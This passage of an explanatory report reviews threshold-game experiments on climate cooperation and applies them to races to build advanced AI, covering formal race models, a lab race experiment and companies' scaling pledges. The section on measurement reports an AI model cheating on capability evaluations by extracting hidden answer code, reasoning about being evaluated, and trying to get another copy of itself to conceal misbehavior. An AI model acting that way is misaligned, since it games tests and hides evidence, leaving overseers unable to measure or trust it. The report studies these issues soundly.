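The standard deviation measures how much groups in the same treatment differ from one another. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent significance test and the 0.84 from the 80 percent target. With ten groups per treatment, the formula gives 1.25 standard deviations. The exact figure is 1.32, because researchers must estimate the standard deviation from the same few groups. Detecting half that difference takes nearly four times as many groups, or about 370 students per treatment instead of 100 in Barrett and Dannenberg's ten-player game.

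In the experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues, groups gave $119 on average when they knew the threshold and $101.40 when they did not, with standard deviations of $19.53 and $22.21. With that much variation, an experiment with ten groups per treatment can reliably detect only gaps of about $28 or more, nearly a quarter of the $120 threshold. The observed gap was $17.60, or 0.84 standard deviations. If that is the true effect, an experiment of this size would find a significant difference only about 43 percent of the time. Reaching 80 percent power would take about 24 groups per treatment.

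Small experiments can also exaggerate effects. With the same spread, a gap must reach nearly $20 to be statistically significant, so any experiment that detected a true gap of $17.60 would overstate it. Success rates are an even less sensitive measure. If all ten groups in one treatment avert the catastrophe, at least five of the ten in the other must fail before Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value below 0.05.

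A finding of "no significant effect" therefore often means that researchers could not determine from the experiment whether there was an effect. In the 2016 experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, contributions were 19 percent higher when players graded one another afterwards, but the t-test implies that the true effect could range from a fall of about 9 percent to a rise of about 47 percent.

Sample size is a serious problem for claims about pledges, grades and ambiguity, but not for the main result on threshold uncertainty. In the 2012 chip game, groups that knew the threshold gave 74 more chips than groups that knew only the range, a difference of about five standard deviations, as estimated from the lowest and highest contributions.

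### Students and representatives

Students who play for their own money do not answer to voters or shareholders. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) tested what happens when players decide for others. All 630 players were undergraduates, so the experiment shows how being a representative affects students, not how experienced negotiators behave.

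In one treatment, each group had 18 students divided into six "countries" of three. One member of each country played the ten-round game for all three, with €120 to spend, while the others watched. The group had to contribute €360, an average of €20 per student, and had a 90 percent chance of losing its remaining money if it fell short. In the other two treatments, students in groups of six or 18 played for themselves and had to contribute the same average. Every group played three games.

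| Groups that reached the target | Six individuals | 18 individuals | Six representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 9 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Second game | 9 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Third game | 13 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

The computer picked the first representatives at random, so the only difference between them and the six individuals was that they acted for an audience with a share in the result. The representatives contributed significantly less than the individuals, relative to the target (*p* = 0.019). The difference in success rates is weaker evidence, since chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four.

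The countries then held elections. Voters re-elected representatives who had given less in the first game and voted out those who had given more. In most groups, candidates could also write election pledges. After the second game, candidates who promised to give less than the others, or less than a fair share, won disproportionately often. They kept their word and gave less than representatives who had promised to be fair. A representative's pledge to voters may work against a pledge to the rest of the group.

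Even so, 10 of the 15 groups of representatives succeeded in the third game, because the fairer representatives gave more to cover the shortfall. The groups of 18 individuals did no better, so representation looks harmful only when compared with a much smaller group. The players also knew the threshold. If it had been uncertain, fair representatives would have had less reason to pay for the others.

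Executives also answer to other people, but a company's owners are unlike the experiment's electorates of three, who saw every payment. The experiment gives some reason to think that people may bargain harder for others than for themselves, but it provides no estimate of how much harder a minister or a chief executive would bargain.

### What the games simplify

Players in these games stand to win or lose tens of euros at most. Low stakes do not invalidate the theory, because multiplying the loss, the price of a chip and the return from it by a million would not move the dividing line between a coordination game and a prisoners' dilemma. But higher stakes could change how far people depart from the theory. Groups with an uncertain threshold gave more than selfish players would have, and people may be less generous when giving costs them more. If so, the laboratory results are too optimistic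 about uncertain thresholds.

The chip games also end after one or two decisions. Hurlstone and colleagues object that players in a one-shot game have only pledges to go on, whereas countries can see what others have done and respond. In their own ten-round game, uncertainty still lowered average contributions, but by much less than in the chip game, perhaps partly because of the repetition. This repetition was still limited, because the players faced one catastrophe and then the experiment ended. Countries that expect to deal with each other for decades have more ways to reward and punish one another.

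A review in the laboratory has an advantage over a real one because players can see exactly what everyone gave, while nobody can observe emissions that precisely. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that the world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025, about 0.1 billion less than in 2024. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), the estimate is too uncertain to show whether emissions have begun to fall. But better data might not be enough. Gupta and van Deursen (2025) warn in *Making transparent the accountability deficit in the global climate regime* that even when countries' reports contain politically important information, others may not use it to hold them to account.

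Most of the games also give all players the same money and the same potential loss. Experiments with unequal players found no consistent harm from inequality, but the differences between players were mild. In reality, the G20 countries produce three-quarters of global emissions, as NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) reports. This concentration could even help, because a few large players might act under uncertainty that would stop many small ones, although the small ones could then free ride. In the chip game, a player who stood to lose €15 would give expensive chips only if the threshold range was at most 15.8 chips wide, while the limit for a player who stood to lose €60 would be about 63 chips.

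Finally, players know the limits of the threshold range and usually the odds within it, while climate negotiators know neither. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that no scientific consensus places the danger at 2°C. A year after governments chose that figure in Copenhagen, they were discussing 1.5°C, and the Paris Agreement includes both. The Magdeburg experiment on ambiguity, the closest laboratory test, gives no reason to expect governments to cooperate more easily than players who know the odds.

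### Comparing the laboratory with Paris

When players faced an uncertain threshold, they set high targets, pledged less than the targets required and gave less than they had pledged. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* allows a rough comparison with the Paris Agreement. The table uses the figures in Mail & Guardian, with emission cuts measured from 2025:

| | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 | Warming by 2100 |
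|---|---|---|---|
| Path that exceeds 1.5°C by the least | 18% | 45% | About a 50% chance of 1.5°C or less |
| National pledges, if countries keep them | 5–8% | 11–15% | 2.6°C |
| Current policies | – | – | 2.8°C |

A separate UN assessment also finds the pledges too weak. It projects that they would leave emissions in 2035 only 6 percent below the 2019 level, or 9 percent if countries also meet their conditional targets (National Herald, *Current climate pledges to cut emissions by just 6 pc by 2035*, 2026). Its warming estimate of 1.7 to 2.3°C is more hopeful because it includes countries' long-term promises, mostly to reach net zero by about 2050. UNEP's estimate is similar, at about 2.1°C, when it includes net-zero targets.

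Countries under the Paris Agreement, like players in the laboratory, pledge less than the collective target and do less than they pledge, but the relative sizes of the two gaps differ. In the 2012 chip game with an uncertain threshold, players pledged 95 percent of the total they had proposed but gave only half of what they had pledged. Under the Paris Agreement, most of the shortfall is in the pledges themselves, which cover between a quarter and a third of the cut needed by 2035. The projected warming under pledges and under policies differs by only 0.2°C.

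One possible reason is that governments expect to face consequences for broken promises. Fransen and Meckling (2026), in *Strategic objectives underpin national climate pledges*, interviewed 40 policymakers and experts, most of whom had helped design their countries' pledges. Interviewees said that concern for credibility led governments to choose cautious targets they could meet. Players in the experiments likewise promised less when they faced fines or binding commitments.

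The small difference between pledges and policies is also partly due to how UNEP counts. A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) put warming at 2.3 to 2.5°C under the pledges and 2.8°C under current policies. The difference has since shrunk largely because UNEP replaced the American pledge with current American policies when the United States left the agreement. Compliance in an experiment would also look better if the experimenter left out the player furthest from keeping a pledge.

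Japan Beyond Coal's *UN “Emissions Gap Report 2025”* lists seven G20 members as likely to meet their 2030 targets with existing policies and nine as off track or uncertain. A country can be on track without much effort if its target is easy or its economy is weak. APSIA's *Stories from Our Community* attributes China's progress to its economic downturn.

### Where diplomats expect shaming to work

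Public criticism might make a government lose an election, a risk that participants who get a bad grade in the laboratory do not face. Dannenberg, Lumkowsky and colleagues (2023), in *Naming and shaming as a strategy for enforcing the Paris Agreement*, surveyed 910 experienced diplomats involved in designing the agreement. They asked about "naming and shaming", which means publicly identifying countries that do too little in order to press them to do more.

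UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can be Effective to Get Countries to Act* reports that 77 percent of respondents agreed with using the Paris transparency rules to compare countries' efforts, and 57 percent expected this to have a substantial effect on climate policy in their own country. Respondents expected shaming to work best in countries with good political institutions, strong domestic concern about the climate, and ambitious and credible pledges, a description that fits much of Europe. They expected less in the United States and least in countries without strong democratic institutions, such as China. Pressure may therefore work best on countries that need it least because their pledges are already ambitious and credible.

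Respondents also wanted scientists and neutral international bodies to do the naming, although earlier studies found that campaign groups and the media do it more effectively.

The survey reaches the kind of people whom student experiments leave out, but it measures their opinions, not their governments' actions. Some of them may also overrate a system they helped build. *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, by Tingley and Tomz, provides experimental evidence from national samples in the United States. Foreign criticism made Americans more supportive of complying with the Paris Agreement, and the effect was larger when the criticised government had partly complied. But public opinion is only one influence on policy, and the United States has since left the agreement.

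*The Paris Agreement's inherent tension between ambition and compliance* (2023) warns that pressure may also lead countries to make pledges they are unwilling or unable to keep. A version of this problem appeared in the laboratory when players could grade only pledges and gave better grades to those who promised more.

In the interviews by Fransen and Meckling, concern for credibility was stronger in less democratic countries, which complicates the contrast between democracies and other states. One interviewee from a one-party state explained that the same government would probably still be in power in 2050, so it had to be sure of delivering. Another, from a democracy, said the president did not expect to be held accountable for a 2030 target. This does not necessarily contradict the diplomats, because a government that worries about its credibility can protect it by promising less. The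 pattern comes from an exploratory analysis of a small sample, so it is best treated as a hypothesis.

### Why the resemblance does not identify the cause

Some of the resemblance between the games and the Paris record is by design, because Barrett and Dannenberg built their games to imitate climate negotiations. More importantly, the resemblance does little to show that uncertain thresholds cause the gaps between targets, pledges and actions, because ordinary free riding is enough to produce them. In the chip game without any threshold, players also gave far less than they had proposed, and most broke their pledges. Uncertainty about climate thresholds could add to the problem, remove a solution to it or make little difference, and the Paris record would look much the same.

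Governments also make pledges for reasons that have no counterpart in the games. Fransen and Meckling identify six strategic aims, including attracting climate finance, improving a country's status and constraining future governments. One interviewee recalled hints that a very ambitious pledge would bring in a lot of money. If the money never arrives, the country may miss its target however well scientists understand the threshold. In Costa Rica, officials used their pledge to protect climate policy from the next administration. Such a pledge can fail because an election changes the government, even if no other country free rides.

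Some governments may care more about local benefits than about avoiding a catastrophe. In the survey that APSIA describes, experts from richer countries named climate change as the main reason for making and honouring pledges, while those from most other countries pointed to air pollution and economic growth. A country can gain cleaner air and growth whether or not others cooperate, so the location of a global threshold may have little influence on its decisions.

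To isolate the effect of uncertainty, researchers would need to compare governments that faced similar costs and benefits but knew the threshold with different precision, or follow one problem before and after scientists narrowed the estimated range for its threshold. Climate change does not yet allow the second comparison because the location of its thresholds is still highly uncertain.

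## Is competition to build advanced AI the same kind of game?

The competition to build advanced AI is only partly the same kind of game. Companies or countries that develop AI too fast may cause a disaster for everyone, much as players do when they give too little in a threshold game. But whoever gets ahead also gains money or power at the others' expense, which has no counterpart in the climate games. The competition can be a prisoners' dilemma, a coordination game or neither, depending on what the players believe about the danger and the prize.

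### Comparing the two games

| Feature | Climate games | Competition to build advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Chips or money | Slower development, or safety work |
| Threshold | A fixed total | The most capable system that people can still control, which changes as safety research advances |
| What sets the danger | The sum of all contributions | Mainly the most advanced or least careful developer |
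| Who bears the loss | Every player | Possibly everyone, including people who take no part |
| Gain from being ahead | None | Profits, influence or military power |

A company that slows down gives up revenue, just as a player in the experiments gives up chips. Safety work is a different kind of contribution because it can move the threshold, so that developers can safely build more capable systems.

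Free riding is harder to offset in AI development than in the ten-round climate games, where generous players often made up for those who gave little. If two AI developers slow down and a third races ahead, their slowness doesn't make the third developer's system any safer, though their safety research might if the third developer uses it.

The difference in the last row changes the players' motives. In the chip game, a player who gives nothing harms the others only by leaving the fund short. In a race, a developer that takes the lead harms those behind it even if no disaster follows. A developer may therefore race because it fears what a rival would do with a lead, even if it would lose little by slowing down.

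### Two firms and a moving threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which two firms face a shared disaster and each gains from being ahead. Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. Unlike a higher catastrophe threshold in the chip game, a higher safety threshold helps the firms, because it lets them advance further without risk.

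Let *D* be the distance of the more capable firm above the safety threshold. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster strikes if it has not struck already, is

hazard = 0 if *D* ≤ 0

hazard = λ₀ + φ(*D*) if *D* > 0.

The first term, λ₀, is a possible jump in danger at the threshold. The second, φ(*D*), starts at zero and rises or stays level as *D* grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Existing systems remain risky until safety catches up, so pausing above the threshold does not remove the danger at once.

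Until a disaster happens, each firm earns profits at the rate

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability),

where α is greater than β and both are positive. A firm's own progress raises its profits, and its rival's progress lowers them. Development has no direct cost.

Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the threshold. They can race, or they can "pace", which means advancing at speed *g* and taking no risk. Racing together makes profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the hazard above the threshold is constant, pacing together is better when the hazard is at least as large as this difference in growth.

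A second cutoff applies to a leading firm whose rival will race whatever happens. By keeping to the threshold, the leader gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α but avoids the hazard for a while. If the hazard is larger than (1 − *g*)α, the leader still does better by slowing down.

When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the rising hazard. The table uses values from one of their illustrations, with α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, which give cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. Payoffs are multiples of a firm's initial profit rate.

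| Effective hazard | Example | Racing together | Pacing together | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Only racing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Only pacing |

These are equilibria in which the firms respond only to their current positions. In the middle region, the firms face a coordination game in which both prefer pacing but neither can bring it about alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader earns 0.345 by racing immediately and 0.340 by slowing down until its rival catches up and then racing.

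This middle region has width (1 − *g*)β, so the coordination problem comes entirely from the rivalry. A larger β also lowers the first cutoff, so stronger rivalry can make pacing possible at a lower risk. This is because the firms gain less from racing together when each firm's progress cancels much of the other's.

Faster safety research usually helps too. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the only equilibrium at a constant hazard of 0.3 changes from racing to pacing. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to distance past the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Racing firms then move beyond the threshold so slowly that the danger stays small for a long time.

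Firms that have already passed the threshold may also prefer to keep going. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the original values, two equally advanced firms do better to pause only if they are less than about 0.06 above the threshold, a distance they would cover in 0.12 units of time by racing. If they are further above it, the growth they would lose and the danger they would still face while waiting for safety outweigh the benefit of later security.

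Pacing can survive in this model even when the danger rises gradually, whereas cooperation in the chip game collapsed when the danger rose that way. One reason is that the firms watch each other continuously and can respond, while the chip players contributed only once. Another is that a leading firm alone controls the danger and can remove it by slowing down.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain. But the model has only two firms, and neither can contribute by doing safety research, because *g* is fixed.

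### Hidden progress

In the model described so far, each firm can see exactly how capable its rival is. In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm deploys new capabilities only after a fixed delay. Until then, the capabilities earn no profits, create no risk and are hidden from the rival.

A firm can now race in secret. If its rival takes *L* units of time to notice, the firm builds a lead of (1 − *g*) × *L*. The rival can then race too, but it cannot close the gap because both firms are moving at full speed.

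With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the same values as before, the formulas give a longest tolerable delay of about 0.61 units of time. A firm that cheats for that long gains a lead of 0.30, which makes its profits about 36 percent higher than if the rival had stayed level. Joint pacing breaks down with any longer delay because cheating becomes profitable. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is only 0.09. These units do not correspond to months or years, but the comparison shows that firms need to see each other's progress much sooner when they think the danger is lower.

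The delay matters only in the middle region. Below the lower cutoff, firms cannot sustain pacing however quickly they deploy. At or above the upper cutoff, racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile even if nobody notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that, between the cutoffs, outside evaluators working inside the companies could help by revealing progress before deployment.

The firms know where the safety threshold is in the basic model and in every extension, including this one, so the model cannot show whether pacing would survive the kind of uncertainty under which players failed in the chip game. Averaging the hazard over possible thresholds would not settle the question either, because the firms would learn about the threshold from each period without a disaster, and they might take their survival as evidence that they could safely go faster.

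### An AI race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a simpler race. They paired participants online and asked each to act as a company developing a technology. In every round, each participant chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

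Two safe players earned 1 point each per round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The player who had gone furthest at the end won another 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only a player who won or tied the race could suffer a setback, which wiped out all of that player's earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the player's share of unsafe moves multiplied by the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the treatment.

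| Maximum risk | Participants analysed | Unsafe moves from round 2 on |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for two predictions they had made before collecting data. The first was that players would act more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. The second was that players' general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect how often they acted unsafely.

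The researchers added the 10 percent treatment after seeing the first results. Players made more unsafe moves in it than in any other treatment, and each difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.049 after correction for multiple comparisons). But 69 percent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent treatment, so the lower risk may not explain the whole difference.

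The payoffs help explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always plays safe, a player who also plays safe every time ties and earns 59 points. A single unsafe move is enough to win, and at a maximum risk of 90 percent it creates only a 10 percent chance of a setback. A player who makes that one move can expect about 99 points, or 103 if the maximum risk is 60 percent. Players needed only a tiny lead to collect the entire prize, so they could win it without running much risk.

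Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the data, and the clearest was that players tended to act unsafely after their opponent had done so. Among players who had just moved safely, the odds of acting unsafely next were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just moved unsafely (*p* = 0.001). In another analysis, which allowed for each pair's usual level of unsafe play, the ratio fell to about 1.3 and was no longer significant (*p* = 0.057). Some of the apparent imitation may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to act unsafely anyway.

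The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After both players had moved safely, those who were further behind were more likely to act unsafely, but this was significant in only one of the two full models (*p* = 0.048 and 0.113). After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated relationship was reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to continue acting unsafely. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these patterns do not isolate the effect of one move on the next.

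More importantly, this race had no shared catastrophe. A reckless winner could lose everything while the opponent kept their own earnings. In the treatment with a maximum risk of 10 percent, two players who always acted unsafely for nine rounds could expect slightly more than two who always acted safely, 61 points each instead of 59. The players also could not make pledges. The experiment is evidence about how people respond to a competitor, but it does not test whether they would restrain themselves, or keep a promise to do so, if one player's recklessness endangered both.

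### Prisoners' dilemma or trust dilemma?

When states rather than firms compete to build advanced AI, the winner may gain military dominance, but the race may also lead to human extinction. Researchers disagree about what kind of game this is. Those who favour racing often describe it as a prisoners' dilemma. Their opponents describe it as a trust dilemma, a coordination game in which each state prefers to show restraint if the other does too, but would rather race than hold back alone.

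*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from the prisoners' dilemma and revises it in two steps. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) presents a trust dilemma over artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed human abilities. The table gives one state's payoffs, which can be meaningfully compared only within a row.

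| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| The same, with greater danger from a mutual race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The same, with a smaller prize as well | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

For the second row, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race makes several disasters more likely, including war and AI systems that seize power. A race also leaves less time for safety research. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. But these effects alone do not change a state's best choice, which is to race. It still gets 4 instead of 3 by racing if the other state holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other state races.

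Racing alone is worth less in the third row because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. Rivals might steal its models or sabotage its data centres, and a small lead might not be enough. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the rival does. On these numbers, however, holding back is never better than racing and is worse if the rival races, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race.

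The payoff from racing alone has to be a little lower still before restraint becomes worthwhile. If it were 2.5, a state would do best to hold back as long as it was at least two-thirds sure that its rival would too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that their numbers represent only a ranking. They also argue that a state that races may convince its rival that it has to race too, which the table doesn't capture.

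Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion from nearly the opposite assumption about the prize. They assume, for the sake of argument, that ASI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and claim that this advantage is what makes racing so dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack before the project was finished. A system that could defeat any army would be a mortal threat to its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to take power at home.

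With their payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival also holding back is greater than one in nine, so they think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. They also expect a project to build ASI to be hard to hide, because it would need enormous data centres. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests a complication, because a rival may see a data centre without knowing how capable the AI inside it has become.

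The conclusion still depends on assigning a payoff of 2 to racing alone and 10 to mutual restraint. Someone who expects the winner to gain a large advantage safely would set the payoff for racing alone above 10, which would make the game a prisoners' dilemma again.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state would rationally race to build ASI despite the danger. The United States believes that building ASI has a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build ASI, which it considers just as bad. It therefore builds. An agreement that cut the chance of China building ASI to 5 percent would reverse the decision, even if ASI became no safer.

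### Which beliefs decide the answer

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat both dilemmas as possible outcomes of one model. Two states each choose to race or pause, and racing carries an assumed 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. Given that risk, the best choice depends mainly on *C*, the harm from a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning safely. It also depends on a state's lead, the advantage of winning and uncertainty about whether artificial superintelligence can be built.

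A simplified calculation shows how these beliefs interact. Suppose the two states are equally capable, so each gets to ASI first half the time if both race or neither does. If only one races, it gets there first 80 percent of the time. A safe win has a payoff of 1 for the winner, and a catastrophe has a payoff of −*C* for each state. A catastrophe is possible only if the winner raced.

| Catastrophe risk from racing | Value of losing safely | Prisoners' dilemma | Trust dilemma | Pausing is best whatever the rival does |
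|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 | *C* below 1.5 | *C* from 1.5 to 7.5 | *C* above 7.5 |
| 5% | 0 | *C* below 6.5 | *C* from 6.5 to 27.5 | *C* above 27.5 |
| 15% | 0.3 | *C* below 0.75 | *C* from 0.75 to 4.95 | *C* above 4.95 |

In the first row, a state racing alone has an expected payoff of 0.8 × (0.85 − 0.15 × *C*), compared with 0.5 if both states pause. The two payoffs are equal when *C* is 1.5. The game is more likely to be a prisoners' dilemma if the risk of catastrophe is lower or if losing the race is worse.

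This calculation assumes equal states, but Roussel and colleagues also find a situation with unequal ones in which the leader pauses, confident that it can still win, while the weaker state cuts corners to overtake it. This is more dangerous than the catching up in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a follower adds no risk until it passes the leader.

In their model, greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build ASI leaves more room for a pause, because a state that races is less sure of winning. Uncertainty about where the danger begins is a separate issue, and none of the three papers on state competition includes it in its model.

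Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is small but growing as people take the danger more seriously. They cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Such polls measure public opinion but are only indirect evidence of how governments weigh a catastrophe against a victory.

It is also not enough for one government to change its mind. Suppose both states put *C* at 5 and expect nothing from a safe defeat, but one believes that racing has a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and the other believes the risk is 5 percent. The first would pause if it could trust the second to pause. But the second does better by racing whatever the first does, and once the first understands this, it races too. Better monitoring would not help, because the more cautious state already knows what its rival will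 do. The two states would need to agree more closely about the danger or reduce the gains from racing.

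## What do the experiments suggest for pledges about AI risk thresholds?

The experiments suggest that AI companies would be more likely to keep a pledge if it set a clear limit, applied to every leading developer and let each company see whether its rivals were complying. The companies' pledges up to December 2026 only partly meet these conditions. No experiment has tested AI companies, so any conclusion about them is an inference from students playing for small sums of money.

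### Two kinds of uncertainty

AI developers do not know how capable a system must be before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, or exactly how capable their own systems are. The chip game reproduces only the first uncertainty, because its players could count the chips the group had given.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran into the problem of measuring capability in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts:

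| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It still judged the model to be below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, because other test scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. A rough measurement may be enough while a model is well below a limit, but near the limit, people can dispute whether the model has crossed it. If companies had agreed to stop at 100 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been within the limit by METR's standard method and far over it if cheating counted as success.

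Measurement error also makes it more tempting to go slightly over a limit. Suppose a company loses *X* if a test puts its model over the limit, and the test result is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range *W* points wide around the model's true score. Near the limit, each extra point of capability raises the chance of a failed test by 1/*W*, so it raises the company's expected loss by *X*/*W*. Doubling the test's error therefore halves the deterrent. The value of a chip had the same formula when the threshold was uncertain, so an exact limit with a poor test could create much the same incentives.

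Unlike anything in the chip game, a model's own behavior can make the measurement worse. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about how it was being evaluated, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR warns that if future models appear to misbehave much less, they may have learned to evade detection.

### Limits that companies choose

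A company can set an exact capability threshold without knowing where danger begins. The threshold is the level at which the company has chosen to act, much as a speed limit is exact even though driving does not become dangerous at one particular speed.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, has four such triggers. Two concern AI that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and one concerns opportunities for AI systems to commit sabotage. The fourth covers AI that can automate research, which Anthropic defines for now as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

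Even a numerical trigger can be ambiguous. Anthropic (2026) later explained in the policy's update log that the doubling in its trigger referred to the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not to researchers' productivity. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier trigger for AI research, but said this was becoming harder to rule out and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

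An agreed trigger could still serve as a focal point. Brown and Kroll's players gave less when the instructions named no target, even though the payoffs were the same. If companies respond similarly, a shared trigger might help them agree on when to stop, even if nobody believes that danger starts exactly at that point. Anthropic and OpenAI currently write their own triggers.

But in the chip game, a shared number did not help much when players gained by ignoring it. A company at an agreed trigger could face a similar temptation, because going slightly further might raise the risk of catastrophe only slightly while winning it customers and a lead over its rivals. The temptation may be strongest at a trigger for automated AI research, since a company that crosses it gains a tool for extending its lead.

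Companies could discourage each other from crossing the trigger by agreeing to hold back only as long as everyone does. Suppose crossing is worth 3 to a company and its rivals' restraint is worth 5. If the rivals are certain to notice and race in response, the company loses 2 by crossing. If they have only a 50 percent chance of noticing, it gains 0.5 on average. The threat deters the company only if the chance of noticing is above 60 percent.

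Such an agreement would effectively add a known threshold below the unknown one, and a company that crossed it would lose out because of how its rivals responded. By analogy with the chip game, this could turn a prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game. But a company that expects its rivals to cross the trigger anyway would not lose their restraint by crossing first, because it doesn't expect that restraint to last.

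A company that judges its own models can also avoid a threshold's requirements by not declaring that a model has reached it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, this problem was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy. Under the old version, reaching a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had been reached.

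### Pledges that depend on rivals

Anthropic previously promised to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In version 3.0, effective February 2026, it made its commitments to delay development depend on them:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
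| All competitors that have or will soon have such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. This argument fits a race in which the danger depends mainly on the least careful developer, but every other company can make it too.

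Suppose two equally advanced companies adopt Anthropic's rules. If both have strong safeguards, each must keep up with the other, but if neither has strong safeguards, the rules do not require either to delay. The rules therefore allow both careful and careless development, much as a coordination game has a good and a bad equilibrium. To move from the bad equilibrium to the good one, one company has to strengthen its safeguards without a guarantee that the other will follow.

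The rules also resemble the behavior of conditional cooperators. In the laboratory, those players usually gave slightly less than the others, which helps explain why cooperation declined. Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors, which would avoid that decline if it judged their safeguards accurately. But it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

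Because the condition covers "all" competitors, a single one without strong safeguards releases Anthropic from its commitment to match the others. In the experiments with deposits, requiring everyone to join worked well because a player who refused also lost the benefits of the agreement. But a developer that never intended to slow down might not care whether the others do.

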